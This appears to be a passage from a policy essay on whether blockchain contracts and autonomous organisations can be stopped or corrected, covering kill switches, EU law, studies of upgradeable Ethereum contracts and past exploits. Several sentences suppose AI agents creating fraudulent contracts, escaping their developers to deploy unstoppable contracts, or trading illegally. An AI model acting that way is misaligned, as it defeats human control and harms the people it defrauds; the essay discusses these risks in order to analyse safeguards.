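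A right to end a contract early can also undo the benefits of commitment, because an organisation that can cancel whenever it likes can threaten to do so unless a supplier accepts lower pay. The parties could avoid this by requiring whoever cancels to compensate the other side.

In their more recent paper on AI agents with cryptocurrency, Marino and Juels suggest testing agents before release for their tendency to create fraudulent contracts, limiting how much money agents can receive and spend, and requiring a human or a more trusted agent to co-sign their transactions. They also want research into kill switches for agents' contracts and into reversible payments. They advise applying these controls only to agents, because blockchain users would reject restrictions on everyone.

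That advice is hard to reconcile with their own point that agents on a blockchain can pass for people. Developers can restrict the agents they release, but an agent that has escaped, or whose developer wants it to be unstoppable, could deploy its contracts without a kill switch. The proposals are therefore more useful against mistakes, such as the agent that gave away $450,000, than against deliberate evasion.

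Kaili Wang, Qinchen Wang and Dan Boneh of Stanford University propose a design for reversible payments in *ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (2022). For a few days after a transfer, the sender can ask a panel of judges to freeze the tokens. If the judges find the claim plausible, the token's contract freezes the tokens until a fuller hearing decides who should have them. If a thief has already spread the tokens among several accounts, the contract can freeze part of each account's balance. Shopkeepers could not be sure of their money until the period ended, and the judges would become a target for bribes. The method also works only for tokens built this way, which excludes ether.

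Singh and Chopra (2018), in *Violable Contracts and Governance for Blockchain Applications*, go further and question whether code should enforce agreements at all. They object that a smart contract, once launched, takes decisions away from the people it binds. They propose a "compact", a formal statement of what each party should do, which the blockchain stores but does not carry out. A program compares the compact with recorded events and reports whether the parties have kept it, broken it or let it expire.

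Their example is a hospital that forbids nurses to share a patient's data without consent. A nurse, Bob, sends Charlie's records to a cardiologist without asking Charlie. A smart contract would have blocked the transfer. Under a compact the transfer goes through, the program reports a breach, and a second rule then requires the hospital to investigate. The hospital may reward Bob for saving Charlie's life if it finds that Charlie was having an emergency and could not consent, or penalise him if he was careless. The breach stays on the public record, so others can consider it when deciding whom to trust.

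This handles unforeseen cases much better than fixed code. But it depends on an organisation that can judge disputes and on people it can punish, whereas the storage suppliers are anonymous and scattered around the world. A compact could show that a supplier had lost a hospital's files, but the supplier would already have been paid. One could combine the two methods by having suppliers leave a deposit, which an adjudicator could take after a breach. Singh and Chopra describe a research programme, not a working system, so their account leaves largely untested how hard it is to write the rules clearly enough for a program to check.

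### Switches required by law

All these designs depend on a founder who chooses to include them. Some people want the law to insist.

The technical options vary between blockchains. Seneviratne compared nine in 2024. On Ethereum, and on BNB Smart Chain, which works in much the same way, the programmer has to write a kill switch into the contract. Cardano's programmers can include conditions that end a contract, and Solana's can keep the power to replace a program. Hyperledger Fabric and Corda are private networks, mostly for companies, where administrators can intervene in a contract. Seneviratne judged that all nine could support a legal requirement for kill switches, but this applied to what programmers could build, not to immutable contracts already running.

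The requirement comes from Article 36 of the European Union's *Data Act* (2023), the rule on smart contracts. It was Article 30 in the Commission's 2022 draft, as listed in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)68*. CoinDesk's *EU Smart Contract Regulations Included in Council's Data Act Draft* (2023) reported worries that most smart contracts could not comply.

Article 36 is narrower than those worries suggest. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VIII*, a law firm's copy of the text, shows that it applies to those who sell applications that use smart contracts, or who deploy smart contracts for others as part of their business, to carry out an agreement to make data available. A lending service such as Compound would normally fall outside it. The storage organisation probably would too, since it keeps encrypted files for their owners and does not share them.

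The EU Data Act requires smart contracts within its scope to have a safe way to stop or interrupt transactions. They must also resist errors and manipulation, control access, allow data to be archived and match the terms of the agreement. According to Osborne Clarke's *What are the implications of the EU Data Act*, sellers assess their own compliance and sign a declaration, and national authorities enforce the rule. The Act does not give these authorities their own means of stopping a contract.

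The Commission proposed in November 2025 to delete Article 36. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, kept the deletion. Its reasons were that the law left terms such as "robustness" undefined, that the compliance checks were burdensome, and that a termination mechanism was "potentially incompatible" with public blockchains built on immutable ledgers. The last reason is weaker than it sounds, because a guardian can pause a contract without changing the ledger of past transactions, as Compound's design shows. The rule excludes contracts that nobody can stop, and whether to allow those is a question of policy.

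In the same month, the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026) opposed the deletion. Its drafter, Brando Benifei, accepted that the rule was unclear but argued that deleting it would remove minimum safeguards that keep such contracts secure and controllable. The opinion was only a draft, addressed to the committees in charge of the proposal.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their position on the wider package. Negotiations will begin once the Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 36 remains law until the two institutions pass an amendment.

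In *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?*, Gayan Benedict (2025), a former chief information officer of the Reserve Bank of Australia, proposes a kill switch that regulators could use if an autonomous organisation's transactions threatened to destabilise financial markets. He imagines an organisation of AI agents that buys stakes in a dozen companies in a morning and trades illegally on what it learns, while its owners stay anonymous. He argues that regulators rely on being able to identify someone responsible, force that person to comply and do so within a known territory, and that such an organisation undermines all three. He also proposes public records of its trades.

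A regulator with a switch could act within hours, whereas a vote would take days. But the anonymous owners in Benedict's own example, who break trading laws, are unlikely to install a switch voluntarily. Regulators would need to deny organisations without a switch something they want, such as access to stock exchanges, which means relying again on outside controls on exchanges and hosts. Governments would also have to agree on who controlled the switch. Benedict recognises that no single country could govern such organisations and calls for international standards. A switch that 30 governments had to use jointly might be very slow to use, while one that any of them could use alone would let the most repressive government decide when to use it.

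### One contract or a network

Most of these designs give someone power over one organisation's own contracts. When organisations depend on one another, the same power can work differently.

| Design | What happens in a network |
|---|---|
| Replaceable rules behind a proxy | Other contracts can keep using the same address, but they also rely on whoever holds its admin key |
| Vote and timelock | Each organisation votes separately, and successive delays add up |
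| Pause guardian | Contracts that call the paused one may stop working too |
| Security council | It can repair only the contracts it controls |
| Emergency shutdown | Another contract may hold the assets and have no function for claiming a refund |
| Dual governance | People who depend on the service through another contract may have no say |
| Expiry | Contracts that still rely on the expired one are left stranded |
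| Reversible payments | Tokens may already have passed through several innocent organisations |
| Violable compacts | An organisation can be a party to another's compact, but someone has to judge disputes between them |
| Regulator's switch | It stops only those contracts that include one |

If a guardian pauses the storage organisation's vault, the insurance contract can no longer check whether a customer's deposit is intact, and the lending contract can no longer collect the suppliers' earnings. Depending on their code, the two contracts may wait, refuse every claim or treat the suppliers as having defaulted. A guardian who sees only the vault cannot tell which will happen, so pausing it to stop a small theft could cause a larger loss elsewhere.

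Repairs can also take much longer. Suppose three organisations must hold nine-day votes one after another, because each needs the address of the previous one's new contract. The repair takes 27 days, by which time the thief in the drain example would have taken 96%. The organisations could prepare their votes together and finish in nine days, but only if they had agreed beforehand how to cooperate. A joint security council would be faster still, but its members would have power over all three treasuries.

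Not every contract in a network needs to be changeable. If the checker is immutable and faulty, the vault's owners can still replace it, provided that they can point the vault at another checker. The founder could therefore make most of the vault's rules permanent and allow amendments, with a 30-day delay, only to a short list of the addresses of the contracts that the vault relies on. Customers would know that nobody could alter their right to withdraw, and someone could correct the addresses that link the network's contracts, which would otherwise be fixed.

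Whoever controlled the address book would still have considerable power, since a false checker could approve payments to anyone. A daily limit on payments from the vault would contain the damage. But the founder would have to include the address book before deployment, and every other organisation in the network would need its own.

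## How much deployed code really cannot be changed

The fear that a network could become impossible to correct applies only to contracts that nobody can change, so the number of such contracts matters. *On-Chain Analysis of Smart Contract Dependency Risks on Ethereum* (Jin, Liu and Monperrus, 2025) reports about 41 million live contracts at the end of 2024. Researchers have estimated the upgradeable share of Ethereum's contracts at 3%, 32% and 63%, and these figures differ mostly because they counted different things.

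### Finding the contracts that can change

Salehi, Clark and Mannan (2022), in *Not so immutable*, looked for proxies, which are contracts that keep their address while someone replaces the rules behind them. A proxy has no function that matches a user's request, so it passes the whole request, unaltered, to the contract that holds the rules. Salehi and colleagues replayed every Ethereum transaction from September 2020 to July 2021 and found 1.4 million contracts that did this.

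Many of these were forwarders, which point permanently to one contract and are used because they are tiny and cheap to deploy. A company that wants to give a million customers a wallet each can publish the wallet's code once and deploy a million forwarders to it. To separate forwarders from upgradeable proxies, Salehi and colleagues checked whether the address of the contract holding the rules was part of the proxy's own code, which nobody can edit. If it wasn't, they decompiled the proxy and looked for a function that could overwrite the address.

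They then grouped proxies that belonged to the same system, such as those of the art marketplace OpenSea, which gave each user a separate proxy. That left 13,088 systems, of which 8,225 (63%) were upgradeable. They also inspected 150 supposed forwarders by hand and found that two were upgradeable. Dividing 8,225 by the original 1.4 million gives a meaningless 0.6%, because it compares systems with individual copies.

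Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum*, applied a similar test to Ethereum's whole history up to September 2022. Of 50.8 million contracts, 7.2 million (14.2%) were proxies that somebody had used. The researchers sorted these into 79,171 groups of similar proxies from the same deployer, drew 385 groups at random and classified one proxy from each by hand. In 124 cases (32%, with a margin of error of about five points), someone could change the rules. This is a share of groups, and the share of individual proxies could be very different because a group may contain one proxy or a million.

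The difference between 32% and 63% probably comes mainly from how the two studies group contracts. If a thousand developers each deployed forwarders to the same popular wallet, Salehi and colleagues would probably count one system, while Ebrahimi and colleagues might count a thousand groups.

Qasse, Hamdaqa and Jónsson (2024), in *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design*, searched contracts' source code instead of studying their behaviour. They collected 44 million contracts, wrote text-matching rules for seven standard upgradeable designs and found such designs in 3% of the contracts. The rules could not detect upgradeable contracts whose source code was private, so the true share is probably higher.

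Very few owners use the power to upgrade. Qasse and colleagues found that only 0.34% of upgradeable contracts, about 4,500, had ever changed. *Proxion* (2024) reports a similar share, 0.3% of all proxies, but in a much larger set, so the total is 51,925 contracts. Many of the contracts that never changed may be abandoned. About 90% of the contracts whose activity Qasse and colleagues examined had received only one transaction, usually the one that created them. An unused power may still matter, since an organisation might need it only once in ten years. But if the founder has lost the key, the contract is immutable in practice, though it would still appear as upgradeable in these studies.

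They also miss some contracts that people can change. Salehi and colleagues left out contracts whose owner can alter a setting but not the code, because these were too common to pick out. If the storage organisation's founder had written a function that let her set the suppliers' monthly payment, a search for proxies would class the contract as immutable, yet she could cut the payment to zero.

### Counting the money

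Suppose a small blockchain has 1,000 contracts, which hold $100 million in total. Of these, 900 are immutable and hold $10 million, and 850 of those are copies of one simple wallet. The other 100 contracts are upgradeable and all different. Three of them, each with a single admin key, hold $80 million, and the other 97 hold $10 million. Of the $10 million in the immutable contracts, $6 million is in a stablecoin whose issuer can upgrade the token's contract.

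| What one counts | Share that nobody can change |
|---|---|
| Contracts | 90% |
| Different designs, counting copies once | 34% |
| Money, by the contract that holds it | 10% |
| Money, leaving out tokens whose issuer can rewrite them | 4% |

Even if 90% of the contracts on a blockchain are immutable, 80% of the money could sit in the other 10%, where anyone who obtained three keys could take it. It is also possible for most contracts to be changeable while a single immutable contract holds most of the money.

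On Ethereum, the answer depends on whether one counts ether or tokens. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines the 500 contracts that hold the most ether to estimate what a thief with a quantum computer could steal. Many contracts publish a log entry when someone upgrades them or transfers their ownership. At least 70 of the 500 had published one, and they held about 2.5 million ether. This is a rough test of whether a contract can be changed, because a custom admin function may leave no such entry, and giving up ownership for good may leave the same kind of entry as transferring it to someone else.

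By comparison, validators had deposited about 37 million ether by February 2026 into a contract with no admin key. By this measure, immutable contracts hold most of the ether. But the deposit contract is part of Ethereum's own infrastructure, hardly the kind of organisation that people fear, and the rules for withdrawing the money belong to the blockchain itself, which developers revise through hard forks.

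Most tokens, by contrast, have admin keys. The same study finds that contracts with these keys account for about $200 billion of stablecoins and tokenised assets such as bonds. That is nearly a third of the total value it attributes to Ethereum, including all ether.

Some contracts have unchangeable code but run on networks whose rules can be changed. Arbitrum and similar networks keep their users' assets in a contract on Ethereum called a bridge. Salehi and colleagues point out that whoever can upgrade the bridge can change the rules for accepting the network's results, so every contract on that network is in effect upgradeable. If the founder had deployed the storage contracts on Arbitrum, she could not have changed them herself, but nine members of its security council could have overridden them. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* estimates that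 a few large networks and bridges hold assets worth about 15 million ether, and notes that many such networks still have administrators who can intervene.

### Who holds the keys and the votes

Salehi and colleagues also traced who could order an upgrade in 7,470 of their systems. They found each proxy's admin address and checked whether it contained code. An address without code is controlled by whoever has its private key. A single key controlled each of 3,558 systems (48%). Known multisigs controlled another 988 (13%), though one person may hold all the keys to a multisig. The remaining 39% were controlled by token votes or by arrangements that the researchers could not identify. The figures date from 2021 and count a $50 experiment the same as a large lending service.

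Control of some of the best-known services has moved from key holders to voters. Balietti and colleagues trace this to the summer of 2020, when Compound, Uniswap and the exchange SushiSwap released governance tokens that gave their users votes. But voting power can be nearly as concentrated as key holders' control, as in the ten DAOs where less than 1% of token holders had 90% of the votes.

Low turnout concentrates control further. If ten large holders own 30% of a DAO's tokens and always vote, but the owners of only 5% of the other tokens vote, the ten cast about 90% of the votes (30% of all tokens against 3.5%). If the owners of half the other tokens voted, the ten would cast about 46% and could lose. Holders may also delegate their votes, which can raise turnout but may concentrate votes further. A list of token owners therefore doesn't fully show who decides.

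It can also be unclear which vote matters. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) lists the voting systems of several large DAOs. Arbitrum, Uniswap, Lido and the lending service Aave each have voting contracts on a blockchain and a separate space on Snapshot. Turnout on Snapshot, where voting is free, may be much higher than in votes that can directly amend the code.

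*Concentration in Governance Control Across Decentralised Finance Protocols* (2025) notes that most research has examined one service at a time, and that few studies have asked whether the same people have influence over several. Such overlap matters for the loops of contracts that nobody can repair alone. If five interdependent DAOs have the same ten large holders, those holders could quickly agree on a joint repair, but they could also agree to loot all five treasuries.

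The same paper mentions that smart contracts can hold governance tokens, which could make a DAO immutable by accident. For example, if an immutable exchange contract holds a DAO's tokens for trading and has no voting function, nobody can vote with those tokens while they are there. If the DAO requires half of all tokens to approve an amendment, and more than half are in such contracts, it cannot amend anything until enough owners withdraw their tokens.

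Nobody appears to have counted how many DAOs have given up their keys altogether. Counting them would be laborious, because one DAO may control dozens of contracts and give up its power over only some of them.

### Contracts that rely on other contracts

Jin and colleagues measured the links between contracts by tracing 11 billion calls made up to the end of 2024. The median transaction that used a contract involved two contracts in 2015 and four by 2024, when 4% of transactions involved more than ten. Contracts increasingly rely on one another, as people worried about unchangeable code suppose.

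But some of the contracts that other contracts use most are upgradeable. By the end of 2024, Circle had replaced the rules of its stablecoin, USDC, three times, and Lido had replaced the rules of its staking token once. An immutable contract that holds USDC therefore depends on a company that can change how USDC works.

Jin and colleagues found that 11 deployers had created half of all live contracts on Ethereum. Most of the largest deployers are themselves contracts, known as factories, which produce copies on request. One factory, CoinTool's BatchMinter, had made 4.3 million forwarders, about a tenth of all live contracts. Salehi and colleagues' method would class these forwarders as unchangeable because each one's own code is fixed, but Jin and colleagues class them as changeable because the deployer controls the contract to which they all point. They list four factories whose copies someone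 can change, which made 8.6 million contracts, a fifth of the total. If their classification is right, the 3% that Qasse and colleagues found is much too low.

They also mapped two services to see whether users could learn about such links from the official documentation. For Uniswap, they started from the 47 addresses in its documentation, 34 of which had made calls, and followed the most frequent calls from each. They found another 18 Uniswap contracts that the documentation omitted. The same exercise for Lido found 25. A programmer who relied on the published lists when replacing a faulty contract could easily overlook another that depended on it. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work by Fröwis and Böhme, who mapped calls in a similar way and found that two in five contracts required trust in at least one third party.

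These maps show which contracts have called each other, but not which could work without the others. An exchange that trades a thousand tokens loses little if one of them stops working, whereas the insurance contract that covers lost files is useless without the storage organisation's vault. The maps would show both relationships as a line between two contracts. They also leave out links outside the blockchain, which would make shutting down the storage organisation painful. For example, a hospital might keep the only copy of its records there.

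### Whether immutability will spread

These studies count contracts rather than organisations. Many of those contracts are wallets, tokens or abandoned experiments, and the studies do not show how many immutable contracts hold a treasury and pay people to work. They cover only Ethereum. Seneviratne notes that the programming language on two newer blockchains, Aptos and Sui, gives developers flexibility to update contracts, so the proportions there may differ.

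Proxies became more common on Ethereum up to 2022. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that by September 2022, 68% of the accounts that had ever created a contract had created at least one proxy, and that proxies took part in more than a fifth of that year's transactions. Some of this growth came from cheap forwarders, so the growth does not show that people were choosing to keep the power to amend.

One reason to expect immutability to increase with age is that a founder can give up an admin key at any time, but nobody can restore its power afterwards. If 5% of upgradeable organisations gave up their keys each year, about 40% of the original group would have done so after ten years, ignoring any that closed. New organisations that start with keys would lower the overall immutable share, and customers might leave immutable organisations for newer versions. The 5% is an illustration, and the outcome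 depends heavily on the real rate, which none of these studies measures.

AI agents could make the raw counts even less informative. A single factory has already made more than four million contracts, and an agent with a little ether could deploy thousands of immutable ones that nobody uses, so a jump in their number would be weak evidence of lock-in. It would be more worrying if immutable contracts held a growing share of the money that pays for services and the customers of those services had no alternative.

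## What happened when unchangeable contracts went wrong

There are detailed records of the few unchangeable contracts that failed badly and of what people could do without editing the code. Sometimes people recovered most of the money, and once they lost access to all of it. In another case, a government tried to stop contracts that were working as their programmers intended.

### The DAO and its accidental delay

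In May 2016 investors put more than $150 million of ether into The DAO, a fund with no managers, whose token holders would vote on which projects to support. According to Baronchelli, it held around 15% of all the ether in existence.

An investor in The DAO who disliked the majority's choices could split off and take a share of the ether into a new fund. During a split, The DAO's contract moved the share to the new fund, paid the investor any small reward due, and only then set the investor's balance to zero. When a contract receives a payment on Ethereum, its own code runs. On 17 June an attacker collected the reward with a contract that responded by requesting the split again. The balance had not changed yet, so The DAO's contract moved the same share again, and repeated this many times until it had moved about 3.6 million ether (some $60 million), roughly 5% of all ether.

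The attacker could not spend the stolen ether at once because it had gone into a new fund with the same rules as The DAO. Those rules locked a new fund's ether for about four weeks while other investors decided whether to join. The delay was not designed to counter theft, but it gave everyone else time to act. Volunteers used part of that time to exploit the same flaw and move most of the remaining ether into funds they controlled before another thief could take it.

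The token holders could not agree on a response quickly enough, so the decision fell to the people who ran Ethereum. They could have accepted the loss, but Baronchelli notes that Ethereum already planned to give people influence over the blockchain in proportion to the ether they held, so a thief with 5% of it would have become very powerful. The price of ether had also fallen by more than 35%.

A milder remedy was a soft fork, a stricter rule under which miners (who added the blocks before validators replaced them) would refuse any transaction that moved the stolen money. Researchers then pointed out that an attacker could flood the miners with transactions that took a lot of computing to check but earned them no fee when rejected. The developers dropped the plan days before it was due to start.

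The remaining option was a hard fork. On 20 July, 33 days after the theft, most operators installed software that moved the ether from The DAO and its offshoots to a new contract, from which investors could withdraw one ether for every 100 tokens. The fork moved only those balances and did not reverse anyone else's transactions, although Baronchelli describes it as taking Ethereum back to before the hack. In an informal poll before the fork, 87% of the votes, weighted by ether, supported it, but the voters held less than 6% of all ether.

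Opponents of the fork had a serious argument, because under the DAO's terms its code overruled any plain-language explanation of it. In an anonymous letter, someone presenting themselves as the attacker claimed the ether as a reward that the code offered to anyone. The attacker kept the money on Ethereum Classic, the chain that continued without the fork.

The fork worked partly because the theft was so large. Almost everyone who owned ether stood to lose if a thief held 5% of it, whether or not they had invested in The DAO. The refund was also easy to calculate, because each token stood for a fixed amount of ether and all of The DAO's ether was in a few known places.

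### Parity's missing library

The next big case involved no theft. Parity, a company led by one of Ethereum's co-founders, published code for multisig wallets. Each customer's wallet was a forwarder that pointed permanently to one shared contract, the library, which contained the logic for moving money. Parity had deployed a new version of the library in July 2017, after thieves used a fault in the old one to take about 150,000 ether.

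The library was itself built like a wallet, but nobody had run its set-up function, which names a wallet's owners. On 6 November 2017 a user called devops199 ran it, became the library's owner and then called the function that destroys a wallet, which deleted the library's code. The 587 wallets that relied on the library still held 513,774 ether, worth about $150 million, but every instruction to move the money now went to an empty address. According to Parity's post-mortem, a contributor had recommended in August that the company run the set-up function. Doing so would have taken one transaction and prevented the accident, but Parity saw it as a convenience and planned to include it in a later update.

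In April 2018 a Parity employee proposed a hard fork to put a corrected library at the old address. All 587 wallets would have worked again immediately, and nobody else would have lost any ether. In a vote weighted by ether, 55% opposed it and 39% supported it. Parity, whose software ran a large share of Ethereum's nodes, said it would not split the chain over the proposal. The developers did not adopt it, and the ether is still locked in the wallets.

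This repair was technically simpler than the one for The DAO, but it would have benefited a narrower group. The frozen ether was about 0.5% of the total, compared with the 15% that The DAO held, and about 60% of it belonged to a single project run by people close to Parity. Other owners of ether lost nothing, and may have gained slightly because there was less ether to sell. With no thief to stop and no deadline, people could keep debating. Many worried that every company with a costly bug would ask for a fork next. One editor of Ethereum's technical proposals had already resigned over an earlier proposal for a standard way to recover lost funds, because he feared that handling it might break Japanese law.

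Those objections have some merit, since a blockchain whose operators rescue well-connected companies would not be neutral. But the outcome was hardly neutral either, because investors in a fund too big to ignore got their money back while 587 wallet owners did not, including some whose only connection to Parity was using its free software.

### Liquity asks its customers to leave

Liquity launched the second version of its lending service in January 2025, again with no admin key. Three weeks later somebody warned the team about a possible fault in the Stability Pool, where people earn interest by depositing the service's stablecoin, BOLD, to cover bad loans. On 12 February the team advised depositors to close their positions as a precaution. The next day it confirmed the fault, and by 18 February it was warning that depositors could lose their funds. The team's public log, *V2 Redeployment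 Updates* (2025), gives no figure for the sum at risk.

The team could do nothing else to the contracts, so it announced that it would launch a corrected copy and abandon the old one as a "legacy protocol". It first aimed for mid-March, then postponed the launch to hold a five-week contest in which more than 800 researchers searched the new code for faults. The new version opened on 19 May, 96 days after the first warning. As far as the team knew, nobody had lost money.

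This case ended better than any of the others, partly because a friendly researcher seems to have found the fault before a thief did. The service was also three weeks old, so few people had come to depend on it, and users could get their money out because the fault did not affect withdrawals.

Leaving was also complicated. Liquity told borrowers to repay soon, while enough BOLD was still for sale at a reasonable price. Borrowers have to repay in BOLD, and the BOLD in circulation roughly equals what they all owe. If 100 borrowers owe 1,000 BOLD each, and one holder has lost the key to an account with 3,000, the last borrowers will be 3,000 short whatever price they offer and will have to leave some of their collateral behind. An orderly exit therefore depends partly on BOLD holders who may not be paying attention.

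Other teams had launched copies of Liquity's code but kept the power to change them. Liquity promised these teams the patches as well, so they could fix the same fault without asking customers to move. But those customers had to trust the teams not to install something worse.

### Balancer's old pools

The fault at the exchange Balancer was much older. Its pools hold several tokens for people to trade, and those who supply the money receive pool tokens representing their share. The contracts calculate a pool token's price from the pool's balances, and a trader can make many swaps in one batch and settle at the end.

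CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* traces one of the thefts on 3 November 2025 step by step. The attacker first exchanged 6,826 pool tokens, which he did not yet have to hand over, for 4,271 of one form of ether and 1,977 of another. That left the pool with less than a millionth of a token of each. Rounding matters at this scale because the contracts count in whole units of a billionth of a billionth of a token. When he requested 4 units, the contract multiplied the request by about 1.218 to convert it and rounded the result, 4.87, down to 4. The pool therefore charged him for about 18% less than he took.

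He repeated this pattern 25 times, until the pool's balances and the calculated price of pool tokens had collapsed. Then he bought 6,846 pool tokens for about 11 of one form of ether and 13 of the other. That covered what he owed, and he kept more than 6,000 ether-like tokens.

Auditors had come close to finding this flaw. In October 2021 the security company Trail of Bits reported a rounding problem in the same mathematical code, used by another kind of Balancer pool, but could not tell whether anyone could exploit it and rated its severity "undetermined". The company's September 2022 review of the pools that thieves later robbed did not cover the mathematical code. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) explains that in 2021 the industry did not consider rounding a serious risk, and that attackers turned to such faults as easier targets ran out.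 An audit of an immutable contract can therefore meet the standards of its time but miss faults that attackers later exploit.

Balancer could stop some of the theft. According to Rekt's *Balancer*, an automatic monitoring system froze the newer pools about 20 minutes after the first alert. The older pools could no longer be paused, and ForkLog reports that they suffered most of the damage. CertiK counts about $130 million in initial losses, including those at two exchanges that had copied Balancer's code along with its fault. This weakens the argument that people can protect themselves by launching their own version.

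Because nobody could pause the old pools, the safest option was to withdraw the remaining money before the attacker did. The security company Certora, working with Balancer, removed about $4.1 million from pools that nobody had attacked yet. Outsiders rescued another $3.9 million. Under terms Balancer had agreed before the attack, a rescuer who returned the money and gave a legal name could claim 10% of it, up to $1 million. Three rescuers on Arbitrum returned about $49,000 between them and gave up the bounty rather than identify themselves.

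Such rescues need no vote or key, so they suit immutable contracts. But the rescuers have to use the thief's method, and nobody can compel them to return what they take. Balancer also required customers who collected rescued money to give up any legal claim over the attack.

The largest single recovery came from StakeWise, a company that could change the token it issues to represent deposited ether. It destroyed about $19 million worth of the token in the thief's accounts. The Block's *Balancer plans to distribute $8 million in recovered funds* puts the total salvaged by Balancer, the rescuers and StakeWise at about $28 million.

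### Four blockchains, four responses

The thefts took place on nine networks, and each network's operators had to decide for themselves whether to intervene. Ethereum, the largest, did not fork.

Berachain's validators stopped their entire network, leaving everyone on it unable to use it, although only one exchange had the fault. The Block's *Berachain distributes hard fork binary to address Balancer V2 exploit* (2025) reports that the validators had new software by early the next day, but the network had to stay closed until the companies that connect applications to it had upgraded as well. Under the new software, the account holding the money could send it only to an address belonging to Berachain's foundation. The account belonged to the operator of a trading bot, who had intercepted the theft and was willing to return the money. By late on 4 November, crypto.news (2025) reported, the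 foundation had recovered everything, about $12 million.

On Polygon, validators refused the attacker's transactions and froze $1.4 million. On Sonic, according to Bankless, the operators changed the rules of the network's currency to block the thief's accounts. CertiK reports that the thief got around this restriction for $3.3 million, which he converted into ether. Some money must have remained frozen, because Beets, the exchange that lost it, later wrote that it had found a way to recover part of the funds.

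Gnosis Chain took the longest. Its validators quickly adopted a soft fork that restricted transfers through the bridge to other networks, which trapped $9.4 million. This did not return the money, and in December Philippe Schommers, who runs the network's infrastructure, announced a hard fork, with penalties for validators who did not upgrade. The Defiant's *Gnosis Hard Fork to Recover Balancer Funds Sparks Debate on Immutability* quotes a software developer who argued that "choosing not to act is not neutrality". One critic wanted strict rules for any future intervention, and another thought the soft fork had already done the damage.

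The fork went ahead on 22 December, 49 days after the theft, though Elem and Talmon record 30 days. Schommers thought validators should eventually lose the power to block transactions. Until then, crypto.news reports, he wanted the community to discuss how and when to use that power.

The validators therefore helped Gnosis's users by using a power that the network's managers planned to abolish. If the managers do abolish it, victims of a similar theft in a few years' time might never recover their money, as happened after Parity's accident.

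### Cetus and the thief's own accounts

On 22 May 2025 an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Cetus could pause its contracts, and its team disabled the main pools within 30 minutes, according to The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library*. By then the money was in accounts that only the thief could control, and Cetus could not reverse the payments.

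Cetus blamed an open-source mathematical library. The library was supposed to check that a number would still fit in the available space after being multiplied by a power of two, but it compared the number with the wrong limit. The attacker chose a number that passed the check but overflowed when multiplied, and so received credit for an enormous deposit after paying almost nothing.

Sui's validators then blocked the attacker's accounts by adding them to a settings file on their own computers that lists accounts whose transactions the software should refuse. Blockworks points out that this required no vote and no change to the blockchain's rules. The block trapped about $162 million of the stolen money, but the rest had already left Sui. Mysten Labs, the company that develops Sui's software, also drafted a change that would have let a chosen transaction move the money without the thief's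 signature, but withdrew it within hours after an outcry.

A week later the validators approved something very similar. The Sui Foundation proposed letting a specified address act as the thief's two accounts, for one transaction each, to move the money to a multisig wallet requiring four of six keys, two each for Cetus, the Foundation and an auditor. The proposal needed a majority of the votes cast, and more than half of all stake (the currency that backs validators) had to take part. The Foundation left its own stake out of the count. Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes, and the vote closed after two of its planned seven days.

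The withdrawn draft and the approved proposal gave people much the same power, but the approved proposal met far less resistance. It had a public vote, a list of exactly two permitted transactions and several key holders to check one another. Validators readily accepted the power in principle but wanted limits on its use.

Sui's users had little warning that this was possible. Bybit's *Blockchain Freezing Exposed* (2025) found that the blocking function had been in Sui's software since April 2023 and became widely known only when the validators used it. BNB Chain publishes its list of blocked accounts, but Sui's is in private files. Six weeks after the theft, the developers of Aptos, a blockchain with similar origins, added a comparable function to their software, apparently encouraged by Sui's successful rescue.

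### Tornado Cash and contracts that worked

In the cases so far, nearly everyone agreed that something had gone wrong, but Tornado Cash divided people because its contracts did what their programmers wanted. Customers pay a fixed sum, such as 100 ether, into a pool, along with a sealed secret. Later they withdraw the same sum to a fresh account by proving mathematically that they know one of the secrets, without revealing which, so observers cannot tell which deposit a withdrawal came from. In 2020, after more than 1,000 volunteers helped generate the numbers that the proofs rely on, the developers gave up their power to change the pools.

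In August 2022 the United States Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use the pools. The Treasury said the service had laundered more than $7 billion since 2019, but that was close to the total that had passed through it, including lawful money. The total included $455 million that North Korean hackers had stolen.

The companies around the service reacted within days. GitHub removed the code from its website, gateway companies stopped passing on requests, and Circle froze the stablecoins in the pools. Many of the businesses that assemble Ethereum's blocks also left out transactions with the listed addresses. At the peak in November 2022, nearly 80% of blocks came through services that excluded these transactions. At that share, a customer's expected wait was about a minute instead of 12 seconds. Use of the service fell sharply but did not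 stop.

Six users sued, including one who had used the service to donate to Ukraine anonymously. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The 1977 law behind the sanctions lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The judges reasoned that the immutable pools were not property, because property has to be something a person can own and keep others out of. Nobody could keep anyone out of the pools, including the sanctioned North Koreans.

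The Treasury argued that the pools counted as contracts or services, both of which its regulations treat as property. The judges replied that a legal contract needs at least two parties, and the pools had no second party. They said the pools were not services either, because a service is work that one person does for another, and customers used the pools themselves as tools. The judges took the worry about money laundering seriously but said that updating the law was up to Congress.

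The ruling covered only the immutable contracts. The same reasoning gives an upgradeable contract much less protection, because someone controls it and can keep people out. An American president could therefore probably not sanction the storage organisation's vault under this law, but could have done so if the founder had kept an admin key. The ruling gives founders a reason to give up the power to correct their contracts, at least in the states that the Fifth Circuit covers. A different court or a new law could remove that reason.

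The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025, before the lower court had carried out the ruling. In April, the lower court barred the Treasury from enforcing the sanctions.

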